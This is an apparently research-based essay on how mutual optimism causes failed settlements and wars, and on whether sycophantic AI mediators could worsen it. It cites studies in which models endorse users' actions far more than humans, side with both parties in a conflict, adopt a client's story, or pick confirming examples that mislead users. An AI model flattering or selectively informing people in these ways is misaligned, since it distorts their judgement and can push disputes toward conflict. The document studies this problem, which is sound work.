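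Lawyers seem to have this bias too. Landeo cites a survey of bankruptcy courts in which 60% of lawyers said they always complied with the rules on fees, while only 18% of judges thought that lawyers did. Experience may not cure the bias because lawyers rarely get feedback and can easily explain it away, for example by blaming the judge for a disappointing verdict.

In *Let's Not Make a Deal*, Kiser, Asher and McShane examined 2,054 real cases in which settlement talks had failed. According to *More Than a Feelin'*, an article on settlement decisions, 61% of the plaintiffs who turned down an offer and went to trial did worse than if they had accepted it. Defendants did worse less often, but it cost them more on average. These figures fit the idea that optimism leads people to refuse good offers, but they don't prove it. A plaintiff who has a 30% chance of winning $1 million and can afford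 the risk is right to refuse $200,000, but will still end up with less than the offer 70% of the time.

### A biased reader and a flattering adviser

These lawsuits are the nearest human model of a mediator who flatters both sides, although no mediator took part in them. The parties have the same evidence, but each privately forms an estimate that favours itself, and they bargain without seeing each other's estimates. Among the pairs who wrote no list in the 1997 experiment, the expectation gap was about 22% of the claim. An adviser would produce the same gap by overstating each side's prospects by 11% of the claim.

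The experiments differ from the case of a flattering mediator mainly in that the students' bias came from their own reading. A party can discount an adviser's opinion much more easily than its own judgement, especially if the adviser is known for flattery. That would make a flattering mediator less harmful than the experiments suggest. But a party that already favours its own side may take the mediator's praise as independent confirmation, and so count the same bias twice.

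It is also unclear how far the two biases would add up. If the mediator only repeats what a party already believes, the gap may hardly change. These experiments can't settle the question, because the researchers varied when people learned their roles and what they wrote down, but not what an adviser told them. The experiments also measured beliefs about the judge and about fairness, so they give no direct evidence about the other kind of flattery, telling a party that its opponent will yield.

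Praise might have added little to the confidence of the students who wrote no list, because they had already given their strengths plenty of attention. But the success of the lists suggests that flattery could do harm in another way, since a party that has just heard how strong its case is may see no need to look for the weaknesses.

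## How much of real war does mutual optimism explain?

Researchers who study wars can almost never ask both sides what they expected before talks failed, as the accident-case researchers could. Mutual optimism probably makes some conflicts more likely, but nobody can say what share of wars it explains. Much of the best evidence comes from unusual cases that researchers can study without a record of what leaders believed.

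Governments rarely write down a probability of victory, and they usually classify their most important judgements. Public statements are a poor substitute, because a leader who wants concessions has a reason to sound confident. Memoir writers know how the war ended, so they may remember doubts they never expressed at the time. A proper test also requires evidence of what leaders believed in crises that ended peacefully, because if leaders are confident in every quarrel, their confidence before a war does not explain why that quarrel became violent. The archives on peaceful crises are usually thinner.

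Even an honest, recorded estimate proves little on its own. A general who gives himself a 70% chance and loses may have judged badly or had bad luck.

### July 1914

Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, points out that when Russia ordered general mobilisation in 1914, a step certain to bring on a European war, both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated. Their war plans, which depended on opposite assumptions about how soon Russia could attack, suggest how both could have been pleased.

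| | French planners counted on | German planners counted on |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's first major attack | About two weeks after mobilisation | About six weeks after mobilisation |
| Germany's army in the west | Weakened by the need to fight Russia | Almost the whole army, free to attack France |
| Result | Germany caught between two offensives | France beaten before Russia was ready |

Each side was partly wrong. Russia invaded East Prussia in August, sooner than Germany had planned for, but Germany destroyed one of the two invading armies at Tannenberg. In September the French and British stopped the German advance at the Marne. As in the untested missile example, the two sides disagreed about one fact that greatly affected the odds.

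However, having a war plan does not show that German leaders expected it to work, because a general staff has to prepare some way of winning whether or not it expects to succeed. After a century of research, historians still disagree about whether German leaders expected a quick victory in the west. The celebrations are also ambiguous, because German leaders wanted Russia to mobilise first so that they could present the war to their own public as defensive. They could have been relieved when Russia did so and still doubted that they would win.

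The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 comes closer to providing a pair of numbers. The Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance of winning. If the Russians' near-certainty amounted to 90%, the two estimates added up to 140%, and a deal would have been possible only if the total cost of the war was at least 40% of the value of what they were fighting over.

### Secret allies and naval battles

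Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub used records of secret alliances to study mutual optimism in a 2016 article, which Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* summarises. Secret alliances ought to make states optimistic, and historians can observe them afterwards. A state with a secret ally is stronger than its opponent realises. Suppose that A and B each have 10 units of military strength and that B has a secret ally with 10 more. If each state estimates its chance of winning as its side's share of the total strength it knows about, A puts its chance at 50% and B puts its own at 67%. The estimates add up to 117%, although neither state has reasoned badly.

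Bas and Schub calculated such sums from data on military capabilities and alliances. With other factors held constant, mutual optimism raised the likelihood of conflict from 2.7% to 4.3%, an increase of more than half. In another comparison, raising the sum of the two estimates from 0.8 to 1.3 increased the likelihood by about a fifth, from 2.6% to 3.1%. (The sum can be below 1 because each state allows for secret allies that its opponent may not have.) Mutual optimism therefore seems to matter, but most pairs of optimistic states still do not fight.

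The conflicts in these data include threats and shows of force as well as wars. Bas and Schub's illustration, the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09, ended without a war, although Serbia and Austria-Hungary had different expectations about whether Germany would get involved. States may also seek secret allies because they already intend to fight, which would produce the same pattern without optimism. But the data leave out alliances that nobody discovered, so the true effect could be larger.

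David Lindsey found a test that requires no estimate of beliefs. His article, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *British naval commanders were somewhat rational in avoiding battles* (2019), covers British squadron battles from 1650 to 1833. An admiral could often avoid a battle by sailing away, and he gave up little by doing so. If an admiral with fewer guns could have left but chose to fight, he probably knew of some other advantage, such as a better crew. The number of guns should therefore be a poor guide to who won the battles that both sides chose, and a better guide when one fleet could not leave.

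Lindsey found this pattern in data on 92 naval battles. In those where one fleet was trapped, was guarding a convoy, had orders to fight or was caught while fleeing, having 60% of the guns instead of 40% raised the share of enemy ships that a fleet captured or sank by about 30 percentage points. In the 34 battles that both sides chose, the same change made a difference of only about 3 points. At Beachy Head in 1690, for example, the Earl of Torrington's council of war voted unanimously to avoid a larger French fleet, but the Queen ordered him to fight, and he lost badly.

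This is good evidence for optimism based on private information. It is also evidence against widespread wishful thinking among admirals, since those who could choose whether to fight usually won when the enemy had no choice. It doesn't show that they learned anything from the enemy's willingness to fight, as Fey and Ramsay's rational parties would. An admiral who only compared the enemy's visible guns with what he knew of his own fleet would have produced the same pattern. Governments' position also differs from that of admirals, because backing down in a crisis usually means giving something up.

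### Overconfidence in games and surveys

Experiments can measure beliefs directly, though the participants are rarely leaders. In *Dead Certain*, Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) describe their earlier wargames, in which people at networked computers played political leaders in a dispute. Men, but not women, overrated their chances of success, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. But the researchers acknowledge that people in a competitive game may attack simply because they are trying to win.

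They therefore gave 130 male students three more realistic crises to handle as president of the United States: a hijacked airliner, a Taliban resurgence in Afghanistan and a possible coup against a socialist leader in Latin America. In each crisis, the student chose to concede, negotiate or attack, then rated from 0 to 10 how likely his choice was to succeed. Students who were more confident of success chose more aggressive policies. But nobody can know what would have worked in an invented crisis, so the ratings cannot show that this confidence was excessive. The students also rated policies they had already chosen, and someone who has decided to attack may talk himself into believing it will work.

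Professionals tend to be overconfident too. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They estimated the chances that various statements about international affairs were true, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they considered 90% likely were true only 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. About two-thirds would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

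Overconfidence of this kind differs from optimism. An official who is 90% sure that his country will lose, when the evidence supports 60%, is overconfident but too pessimistic. If officials in two countries are all 90% sure that the same country will win, they may be overconfident, but they agree and can settle.

Another of Friedman's results is closer to mutual optimism. For 280 questions, he asked some officials to estimate the chance that a statement was true, and others the chance that its opposite was true. For example, some estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to the two versions should have added up to 100%, but came to 110%. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement might be true than how it might be false.

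Something similar could happen if two governments each asked their own staff, "How likely are we to win?" If the wording had the same effect as in the survey, the two answers would add up to 1.1, a summed tilt of 0.1. In the earlier example, a tilt of that size halved the bargaining range and raised the share of disputes with no possible deal from 2% to 16%. This extrapolates from quick answers to questions in which the officials had no stake, but it suggests that two governments could become mutually optimistic without anyone flattering them.

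Some randomly chosen officials first spent about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their Brier scores, which measure the average squared error of a person's estimates, averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). They did better almost entirely because they expressed less certainty. They still did worse than someone who always answered 50%, who would have scored 0.25. But the training worked better than the paragraph about bias in the accident case, perhaps because these officials had no side to defend.

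Officials may also judge better when they take their time. Friedman cites David Mandel and Alan Barnes, who analysed 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found that the forecasts were not confident enough. But leaders don't always ask for careful analysis. According to Friedman, senior members of the Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq, and relied on an intuition that American forces could easily stabilise the country.

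### Advisers who report what pleases

The closest human precedent for a flattering mediator is the adviser who tells a ruler what the ruler wants to hear. Political scientists have looked for the effects of such advice in personalist regimes, where one person holds power and no institution can easily restrain or remove him. In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, Weeks (2012) argues that insiders in some dictatorships can hold the leader accountable for foreign policy, and that civilian insiders are more sceptical of using force than the officers who support a military junta.

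Koning (2022), in *Why Putin is Losing*, reports results from Weeks's later work on wars between 1921 and 2007. Personalist dictators started wars more often than democracies or dictatorships whose elites could constrain the leader. They also lost between 56% and 73% of the wars they started, compared with between 26% and 28% for the other two groups.

This is what one would expect if personalist leaders heard too much good news, and Koning names sycophantic advisers as one cause. But he also mentions that these leaders face few constraints and have often used violence to stay in power. Either fact could explain why they start so many wars, and the lack of constraints could also explain why they lose so many. A ruler who expects to survive a defeat may knowingly start a war with a 40% chance of success, when an elected leader would want much better odds. Revolutions also tend to bring aggressive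 leaders to power and often end in personalist rule, so a leader's aggressiveness and a circle of flatterers may have the same origin. The figures show that personalist regimes have a bad record, but not how much of it is due to flattery, because they include no measure of what advisers said.

McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, explains how flattery could contribute. Personalist leaders choose advisers for loyalty more than competence, and those advisers rarely challenge even absurd judgements because they fear for their jobs or their lives. Leaders who rose to power by trusting their instincts may see no reason to stop. They also get little of the feedback that makes weather forecasters good at predicting rain, since they fight few wars and can treat each failure as a special case. This is plausible, but McDermott applies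 general psychological findings to such leaders without testing them on the leaders themselves.

Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shows how difficult it is to isolate the effect of flattery. Koning, writing two weeks after the invasion began, described Russian vehicles stranded without fuel and Ukrainian resistance much stronger than Putin had anticipated. Flattery may have made Putin's mistake worse, but he could have made it without any, since most Western analysts had also expected Russia to prevail and had no reason to please him.

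The precedent may also understate the danger of a mediator that flatters both sides. A ruler's advisers usually inflate only one side's assessment of its chances, whereas a mediator that inflates both can eliminate the bargaining range by inflating each half as much.

### When both sides agree about the odds

Some wars can start without any optimism. In Fearon's example of a commitment problem, both sides know that A's chance of victory will rise from 60% to 90%, and A cannot commit to staying moderate afterwards. If war costs each side 0.1 of the prize's value, B expects 0.3 from fighting now. After the shift, B's minimum terms will be zero, and A will be able to claim the whole prize.

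A can try to compensate B by giving it the whole prize until the shift. If *w* is the share of the prize's total value that comes before the shift, B can get at most *w* by staying at peace, and it will attack if *w* is less than 0.3. If the shift is two years away and the prize is a province that will be valuable for generations, *w* is tiny, and no offer from A would satisfy B.

A candid mediator could only confirm that B's fear is justified. If B had not noticed its decline, candour would give it a reason to attack. The effect of flattery depends on whether it concerns the present or the future. If the mediator persuades B that its chance today is 55% instead of 40%, fighting now seems worth 0.45 to it, and B will attack even if *w* is as high as 0.44.

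Flattery about the future can delay a war. Suppose *w* is 0.2 and the mediator convinces B that its later chance of winning will be 35%, when it will really be 10%. B now expects to keep at least 0.25 of the prize after the shift, so it will accept half of what the prize yields until then, since 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.3, the same as it expects from war. The false assurance keeps the peace, but B later loses the whole prize.

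Private information is another rival explanation, because it can lead to war even if nobody's estimate is biased. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, ask whether any bargaining procedure could always prevent this. They only have to consider procedures in which both sides report what they know and neither gains by lying, because some procedure of that kind can reproduce the outcome of any other. If states are uncertain about each other's strength, war would do little enough harm and either side can reject a deal, every procedure leaves some risk of war. If they are uncertain only about how much harm war would do to each other, some procedures avoid war completely.

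These causes can operate in the same crisis, which makes it harder to tell how much each one explains. In 1914 German generals feared that Russia's rearmament, due for completion in about 1917, would leave Germany unable to win a later war. That gave them a reason to fight at once even if they had only moderate hopes of victory. A general who argued that summer that Germany could still win may have been optimistic about the war, or he may have feared that Germany could not win a later one.

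## Does AI flatter whichever side consults it, and does that change what people do?

If both sides of a quarrel consult the same AI model, each may hear that they are right, and tests show that this often happens. The effect on people is less clear. In some experiments flattery makes them more sure of themselves and less willing to apologise, while in others a sycophantic AI brings people with opposite leanings closer together.

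### Both sides of the same quarrel

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests this behaviour most directly. The study used 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and readers judge whether the writer behaved badly. Readers had sided with the writer in all of them. GPT-4o retold each conflict as the other person might have told it. Eleven models then judged the two versions separately, and could answer only that the narrator was in the wrong or was not. On average, the models judged that neither narrator was in the wrong in 48% of the conflicts.

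The models also replied to both versions at length. The table shows how often they took both sides in each of three ways. (Open-weight models are ones that anybody can download.)

| Model | Cleared both people | Sympathised with both | Accepted how both framed the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% | 52% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15% | 44% | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 47% | 81% |
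| GPT-4o | 40% | 69% | 74% |
| Seven open-weight models | 49–68% | 51–81% | 70–92% |

Tossing a coin for each verdict would clear both people 25% of the time. Gemini, Claude and GPT-5 cleared both slightly less often than that, and the open-weight models much more often. A low rate doesn't prove good judgement, because a model that blamed everyone would score zero. GPT-5 seldom cleared both people outright, but it accepted both of their framings in four out of five conflicts. A mediator like that would rarely question the assumptions behind each party's confidence.

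Flattery may not explain all of the 48%. The models saw one account at a time, and even a fair judge who hears only one side may well sympathise with it. That explanation would not apply to a mediator that has heard from both parties. The verdicts also concern blame, which is separate from a party's chances of winning a war.

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 conflicts from the same forum and then altered the text. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of the verdicts, which is about as often as the models changed their answers when they judged the same text again. Changes in point of view flipped 24.3%. These changes kept the narrator's version of events but rewrote it either as a plain first-person account, without the forum's usual slang, or in the third person, with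 the narrator as "the main person". Neither gave the opponent's side, so the result shows how much a verdict depends on the way someone tells a story, but not that models agree with whoever is speaking.

Narrators who added that they didn't think they had done anything wrong received slightly more blame, so the models did not simply defer to them. Asking for a verdict made a much larger difference. When instructed to choose one, the models put the fault on the narrator alone in 38% of cases. When given only the story, they did so in 9%, and most of the replies offered support and practical advice. (The 9% is approximate because another model sorted these open-ended replies into categories on which human checkers often disagreed.) A private session with a mediator is a conversation, so a party may get a fairly candid ruling if it asks for one, but is more likely to get sympathy if it just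 describes its grievances.

A newer model adapted to its user in a similar way. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how to divide a £97 lottery prize between the winner and a malaria charity. All 20 times, it allocated the whole prize to the charity. When it advised people on the same decision in conversation, it suggested donating £37 on average, compared with £36 for human advisers. Maier and colleagues think the model came close to the human figure by accommodating its users' views. If so, a mediator's answer to an auditor's neutral question might be a poor guide to what it tells the parties.

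### Adopting a client's story

Lawsuits are closer to the disputes in which optimism prevents a deal, and researchers have tested newer models on these too. For *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 25 legal experts turned 461 Chinese and American court opinions into pairs of accounts, one giving what the client believes and the other what the court found. A model playing the lawyer interviews a simulated client, who knows only the first account, for up to ten turns and then writes a memo on the case. A panel of AI models marks the interview and the memo against the court's findings and criteria written by the experts.

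GPT-5.5, the best of the 26 models, covered 84% of the relevant facts but dealt correctly with only 58%. Zhang and colleagues treat a wide gap between these scores as a sign of sycophancy, because the model has accepted the client's story without correcting it. In one dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 made no unsupported claims and covered 95% of the facts, but dealt correctly with only 10%. It based the case on the client's theory of unpaid wages without first checking whether a contract or company policy entitled the client to the bonus.

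Poor legal skill alone could produce the same gap. To tell it apart from flattery, the researchers would have to rerun each case with the opposing party as the client and see whether the model then favored that party. The models did worst with clients who deferred to them or volunteered little. They did nearly as well with clients who challenged them as with cooperative ones. This suggests that the party who most needs a mediator's correction may be the least likely to get it.

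### Compared with human advisers

All advisers flatter people to some extent, so it matters how much more AI does it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a *Science* article by much of the team behind *ELEPHANT*, reports that AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. That figure appears to be in percentage points, which would make the difference much larger than a 49% relative increase. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* treats it as a relative increase, describing a model as 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm someone's view.

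The 49 is a gap in percentage points, averaged over three sets of questions. On general requests for advice, humans endorsed the person's actions or plans in 39% of cases, and the models' average was 48 points higher, or about 87%. A rate 49% higher than the human one would have been only 58%. The Decoder, a technology news site, also reads the chart in points, with individual models between 38 and 55 points above the human rate. In Reddit conflicts where readers had blamed the writer, the models endorsed the writer's actions 51% of the time, against a human rate of zero, from which no percentage increase can be calculated. They endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest acts. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is 49.

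The 87% covers only clear-cut replies. An earlier version of the article, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, defines the endorsement rate as

endorsing replies / (endorsing replies + non-endorsing replies)

and leaves out replies that were neutral or only implied approval. For a typical model, that left 885 of the 3,027 advice questions. The researchers report that models still endorse actions much more often than humans when the count includes the other replies.

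Maier and colleagues object that most of the human answers came from Reddit, where people like to argue. They therefore had ordinary participants advise each other on the lottery decision. Counting implied approval as affirmation, they found that 47% of these human advisers affirmed what the other person wanted to do, compared with 87% of the AI advisers. Advisers of both kinds almost never challenged the plan outright. The gap is therefore about 40 points even when the human advisers aren't drawn from Reddit, and it holds for a model from 2026.

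Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend in sycophancy over time. Sycophancy may persist partly because developers train models on people's choices between pairs of replies. In the choices that Cheng and colleagues examined for *ELEPHANT*, people tended to prefer the more validating reply, though the difference was small.

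Simple remedies did not work well in that study. Models asked to be less affirming "when it is appropriate" either stopped affirming almost entirely or carried on as before. Rewriting the conflicts in the third person reduced the share in which GPT-4o cleared both people only slightly, from 40% to 35%. Further training helped more, and a model that the researchers trained to put weight on responsibility cleared both people in 23% of conflicts.

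### Surer of being right

Cheng and colleagues' *Science* article also reports three experiments on how flattery affects people, with 2,405 American participants. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict described on Reddit, where readers had blamed the writer, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the writer's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

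| | Change in belief that one was right | Change in willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, first experiment | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, second experiment | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The figures are differences between the approving and disapproving AI on a seven-point scale. They are smallest, though still substantial, for real conflicts, where people presumably arrived with firmer opinions. The approving AI also affected what people wrote to the other person. Of those who had received approval, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. This may be partly because the approving AI was less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

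The participants in these experiments weren't bargaining, and feeling more in the right is different from expecting to win. Still, the accident-case experiments suggested that people's ideas of a fair settlement matter at least as much as their predictions of what the judge will decide. Someone who sees less reason to apologise will probably also be less willing to concede.

The results also bear on whether people would discount an AI's flattery, as rational parties would if they knew it tended to flatter. In the second experiment, participants trusted a reply less if they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. In the real conflicts, people were about equally likely to call the AI objective or unbiased whether it had instructions to approve or disapprove. They also trusted the approving AI more and were more willing to use it again.

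Even people who notice flattery may not discount it. Participants in Maier and colleagues' study rated the AI as more sycophantic than the human advisers, but also as more trustworthy and rational. The more sycophantic they found an adviser, the less manipulative they thought it was. A party that thinks this way would treat a mediator's agreement as a reason to believe the mediator.

The experiments in *Science* had no group that decided without an AI. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the experiments therefore can't show how a sycophantic AI affects someone who would otherwise have consulted nobody. Approval may have made people more stubborn, or disapproval may have made them more contrite. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked a neutral comparison, and explain that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval.

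The problem is most serious in the experiment with real conflicts. There the disapproving AI was instructed to find fault whatever the person had done, so it was biased in favour of the absent opponent and no more candid than the approving one. The difference of 1.04 points is therefore between two AIs biased in opposite directions, and the effect of a candid mediator would presumably fall somewhere between theirs.

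### Misleading a rational listener

An AI can flatter a user without praising them or even saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes how this can mislead someone who reasons perfectly but trusts the source. A user sees some evidence, settles on a hypothesis and tells it to the AI. A sycophantic AI then supplies examples that would be typical if the hypothesis were true. The user takes them for a fair sample and becomes steadily surer of the hypothesis. An unbiased AI would ignore the hypothesis and supply examples from the world as it is, and after enough of them the user would approach the truth.

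Across many users, this extra confidence brings no progress. Let *p*(*h* | *d*<sub>0</sub>) be the probability that a rational user gives to hypothesis *h* after seeing the initial evidence *d*<sub>0</sub>, and suppose that users choose their hypotheses with these same probabilities. Each then receives one more example, *d*<sub>1</sub>, that fits the chosen hypothesis. Batista and Griffiths show that

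average of *p*(*h* | *d*<sub>0</sub>, *d*<sub>1</sub>) = *p*(*h* | *d*<sub>0</sub>)

The average belief does not change, because the examples reflect only what users already thought. Users become surer of whichever hypothesis they began with, right or wrong, and no more of them are right than before.

A hypothetical lawsuit shows how this could produce mutual optimism. Suppose that one party has a strong case and the other a weak one, and that each is equally likely to have the strong one. A strong case should have 70% of the documents in the file in its favour, and a weak case 30%. The file contains ten documents that favour A and ten that favour B, so the evidence favours neither side. A tells the mediator that it thinks its case is strong, and the mediator shows it seven documents for A and three against. If A takes these ten for a fair sample, it becomes 97% sure that its case is strong.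 The mediator shows B seven documents for B and three against, and B becomes 97% sure of the opposite. If strong cases win 80% of the time and weak ones 20%, each party now puts its own chance of winning at 0.78, and the two estimates add up to 1.56.

Every document is genuine, and each party has seen some bad news. Checking the mediator's statements for accuracy would reveal no errors. The parties could discover the problem only by learning how the mediator chose the documents or by comparing what it showed each of them.

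Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with a guessing game. They showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. People often guess that the numbers go up by two. In each of three rounds, players stated a guess and how sure they were of it, and then an AI based on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. The researchers varied how the AI chose these sequences.

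| How the AI behaved | Players who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Gave sequences that contradicted the player's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the player, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% |
| Gave sequences that fitted the player's guess | 8.4% |
| Default behaviour | 5.9% |

The default AI, which was not told to flatter, also raised players' confidence about as much as the openly sycophantic versions did, even though its players usually guessed wrong. Those errors seem to have come more from the choice of examples than from praise, since players who received praise found the rule at least as often as those with the default AI.

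The default AI may not have been flattering anyone, though. Sequences such as 8, 10, 12 are an obvious way to continue 2, 4, 6, and a model might offer them regardless of what the player had guessed. The groups are also not perfectly comparable, because about 16% of those with random sequences left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the AI confirmed. The random group's score may therefore partly reflect the persistence of those who stayed. And contradicting people's guesses did not help them significantly more than confirming the guesses did, which is not what the theory would lead us to expect.

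### When a sycophantic AI brings people together

The game and the experiments on personal conflicts compare different kinds of AI, but Conlon and Schwardmann also compared a sycophantic AI with no AI. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, forecasting share prices, sharing money with a stranger and contributing to a common fund. To avoid choosing tasks that suited their hypothesis, they used nearly all of an existing collection. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, while others talked to an ordinary AI chatbot or to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

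The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning, and it offered about five supporting arguments for every three opposing ones. Yet it moved people away from their initial leanings. People who leaned one way and people who leaned the other made different choices on average, and talking to the chatbot narrowed this difference by 0.22 standard deviations. The chatbot clearly narrowed the difference in ten of the 30 tasks and clearly widened it in only one.

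Few of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed expected this result, and 82% predicted that the AI would push people further apart. The observed effect did not differ reliably between moral and other questions, or by whether a decision depended on what someone else would do. Participants also became more confident that they had chosen well, by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 in the rest. Some of the added confidence was justified in the tasks with a correct answer, where accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations.

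The more sycophantic chatbot was 59 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the person's leaning, and it moved people towards the middle less than the ordinary chatbot did. But people who used it did not end up detectably further apart than those who had decided alone. They also found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. In the *Science* experiments, participants had preferred approval to criticism, so perhaps people like some flattery but don't want more than they already get.

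The most likely explanation is that the chatbot's information outweighed its flattery. Someone who has thought only of reasons for their own view learns something from reading three arguments against it, even alongside five in favour. The same may be true of a litigant. In the accident case, thinking about the weaknesses of their own side helped people settle, and a chatbot that mentions some of those weaknesses could have some of the same effect.

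This is less certain to happen in a real dispute. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had a leaning but no opponent, no grievance and no role to defend. A party that has spent months preparing its case has already heard most of the arguments for it and may have answers ready for those against it. Extra confidence could also do harm that these experiments would not reveal, because a party that feels surer of its estimate will be slower to change it when the other side refuses an offer.

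Maier and colleagues' study also included a group that got no advice, and it involved real money. Participants decided how much of the £97 they would give to the malaria charity if they won it. Those who had talked to ChatGPT-5.5 gave £25.80 on average, those who had talked to another person gave £28.30, and those who had talked to nobody gave £30.40. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The AI affirmed nearly everyone and impressed them, but did not measurably change how much they gave.

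This is weaker evidence against an effect than it may seem. The comparison between AI advice and no advice only slightly favours there being no difference. More importantly, average donations can hide the effect that matters most for bargaining. If flattery led generous people to give more and selfish people to give less, the average could stay the same while the two groups moved apart. Conlon and Schwardmann's measure would detect such a split.

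The experiments conflict less than they appear to. Cheng and colleagues and Conlon and Schwardmann both found that more flattery leaves people closer to where they started, but they compared flattery with different alternatives. A flattering mediator could be worse than a candid one but better than none, because its effect on a negotiation depends on what the parties would otherwise have believed.

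In the running example, suppose that without a mediator A and B would each overrate their own chances by 0.15, which leaves them no bargaining range. A mediator then gives each an assessment that is too high by only 0.08, and both accept it. The errors add up to 0.16, which is less than the total cost of 0.20, so both would accept any division that gives A between 0.58 and 0.62. With a candid mediator, the range would have been 0.50 to 0.70. But if the mediator's flattery adds to the parties' own bias instead of replacing it, even slight flattery moves them further from agreement.

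The conversations in all these experiments were also short. According to Scientific American, Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University has found that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model. Peace talks can last for months, so a mediator that is mildly sycophantic at the start may become more so.

None of these studies has one AI advise both sides of a negotiation. *ELEPHANT* includes both sides of each quarrel but has no participants who act on the advice. The other experiments measure how advice changes people, but nobody in them has to reach an agreement with an opponent who has consulted the same AI. Researchers could test this with the accident case by giving both students a private session with the same AI before they predict the award. They could then compare the expectation gaps and settlement rates with those of pairs who had a candid AI or none.

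### Litigants and soldiers

The closest evidence from real disputes concerns Americans who sue without a lawyer. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) examined about 2.8 million federal civil cases. Plaintiffs without lawyers brought 11.3% of the cases filed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.9% of those filed since. By the summer of 2025, their share had passed 22%. The rise could have many causes, but its timing fits the spread of AI tools that can draft a complaint, the document that begins a lawsuit.

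Cohen-Sasson then looked for signs of AI in 12,842 complaints, such as sentences of unusually even length and words that AI models overuse. Some complaints from before 2022 also have these features. After adjusting for this, he estimates that about 14% of complaints written since then without a standard court form show signs of AI drafting.

| Complaints since ChatGPT's release, not on a court form | Signs of AI | No such signs |
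|---|---|---|
| Median legal citations per 1,000 words | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's first case in the sample | 79% | 70% |
| Dismissed, among cases that had ended | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The AI-flagged complaints look more professional, but courts dismiss them more often. Only 47 flagged cases had reached a clear judgment, too few to draw any conclusion from the difference in wins. Many recent cases are still open, so the dismissal rates may change.

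Cohen-Sasson offers flattery as one of several explanations. A model that accepts a litigant's view of a dispute may make a weak claim seem worth bringing, which would fit what Zhang and colleagues observed with simulated clients. But AI may also add citations without adding the facts a court looks for, or it may make suing easier, so that people bring weak cases they would once have dropped. The data can't separate these explanations because they don't include what the litigants expected or what any AI told them. Some litigants may have used AI only to write the complaint, without asking about their chances. The data also don't show whether these plaintiffs turned down reasonable settlements, which a theory of mutual optimism would predict.

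The work on war is all theoretical. Kwik (2025), in *Digital Yes-Men*, considers AI systems that help military staff choose targets and make plans. He argues that a system that agrees with its users would worsen their biases in the short term and lead the whole organisation to trust it too much in the long term. A commander who has come to rely on such a system may stop looking for contrary advice, which resembles a problem that personalist leaders have with human advisers.

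If two rival headquarters each used a system like this, their plans could rest on incompatible assumptions, as the French and German plans did in 1914. Kwik doubts that designers can remove sycophancy completely, so he recommends that armies also train the people who use these systems and develop procedures for limiting the damage. That training would have to do more than remind officers that the advice comes from a machine, because people in the *Science* experiments who thought their advice came from an AI trusted it less but followed it just as much.

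## What would a mediator have to say to make a deal more likely?

A mediator can make a deal more likely by lowering what a party expects to win, correcting a party that underestimates the cost of fighting, or warning a party that the other side will refuse a hard offer. All of this is unwelcome news, and it helps only if the party believes it. Theorists of mediation have mostly studied when a party will believe such news, and they worry about a mediator who exaggerates it, whereas a flatterer would play it down.

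### Peacemakers exaggerate too

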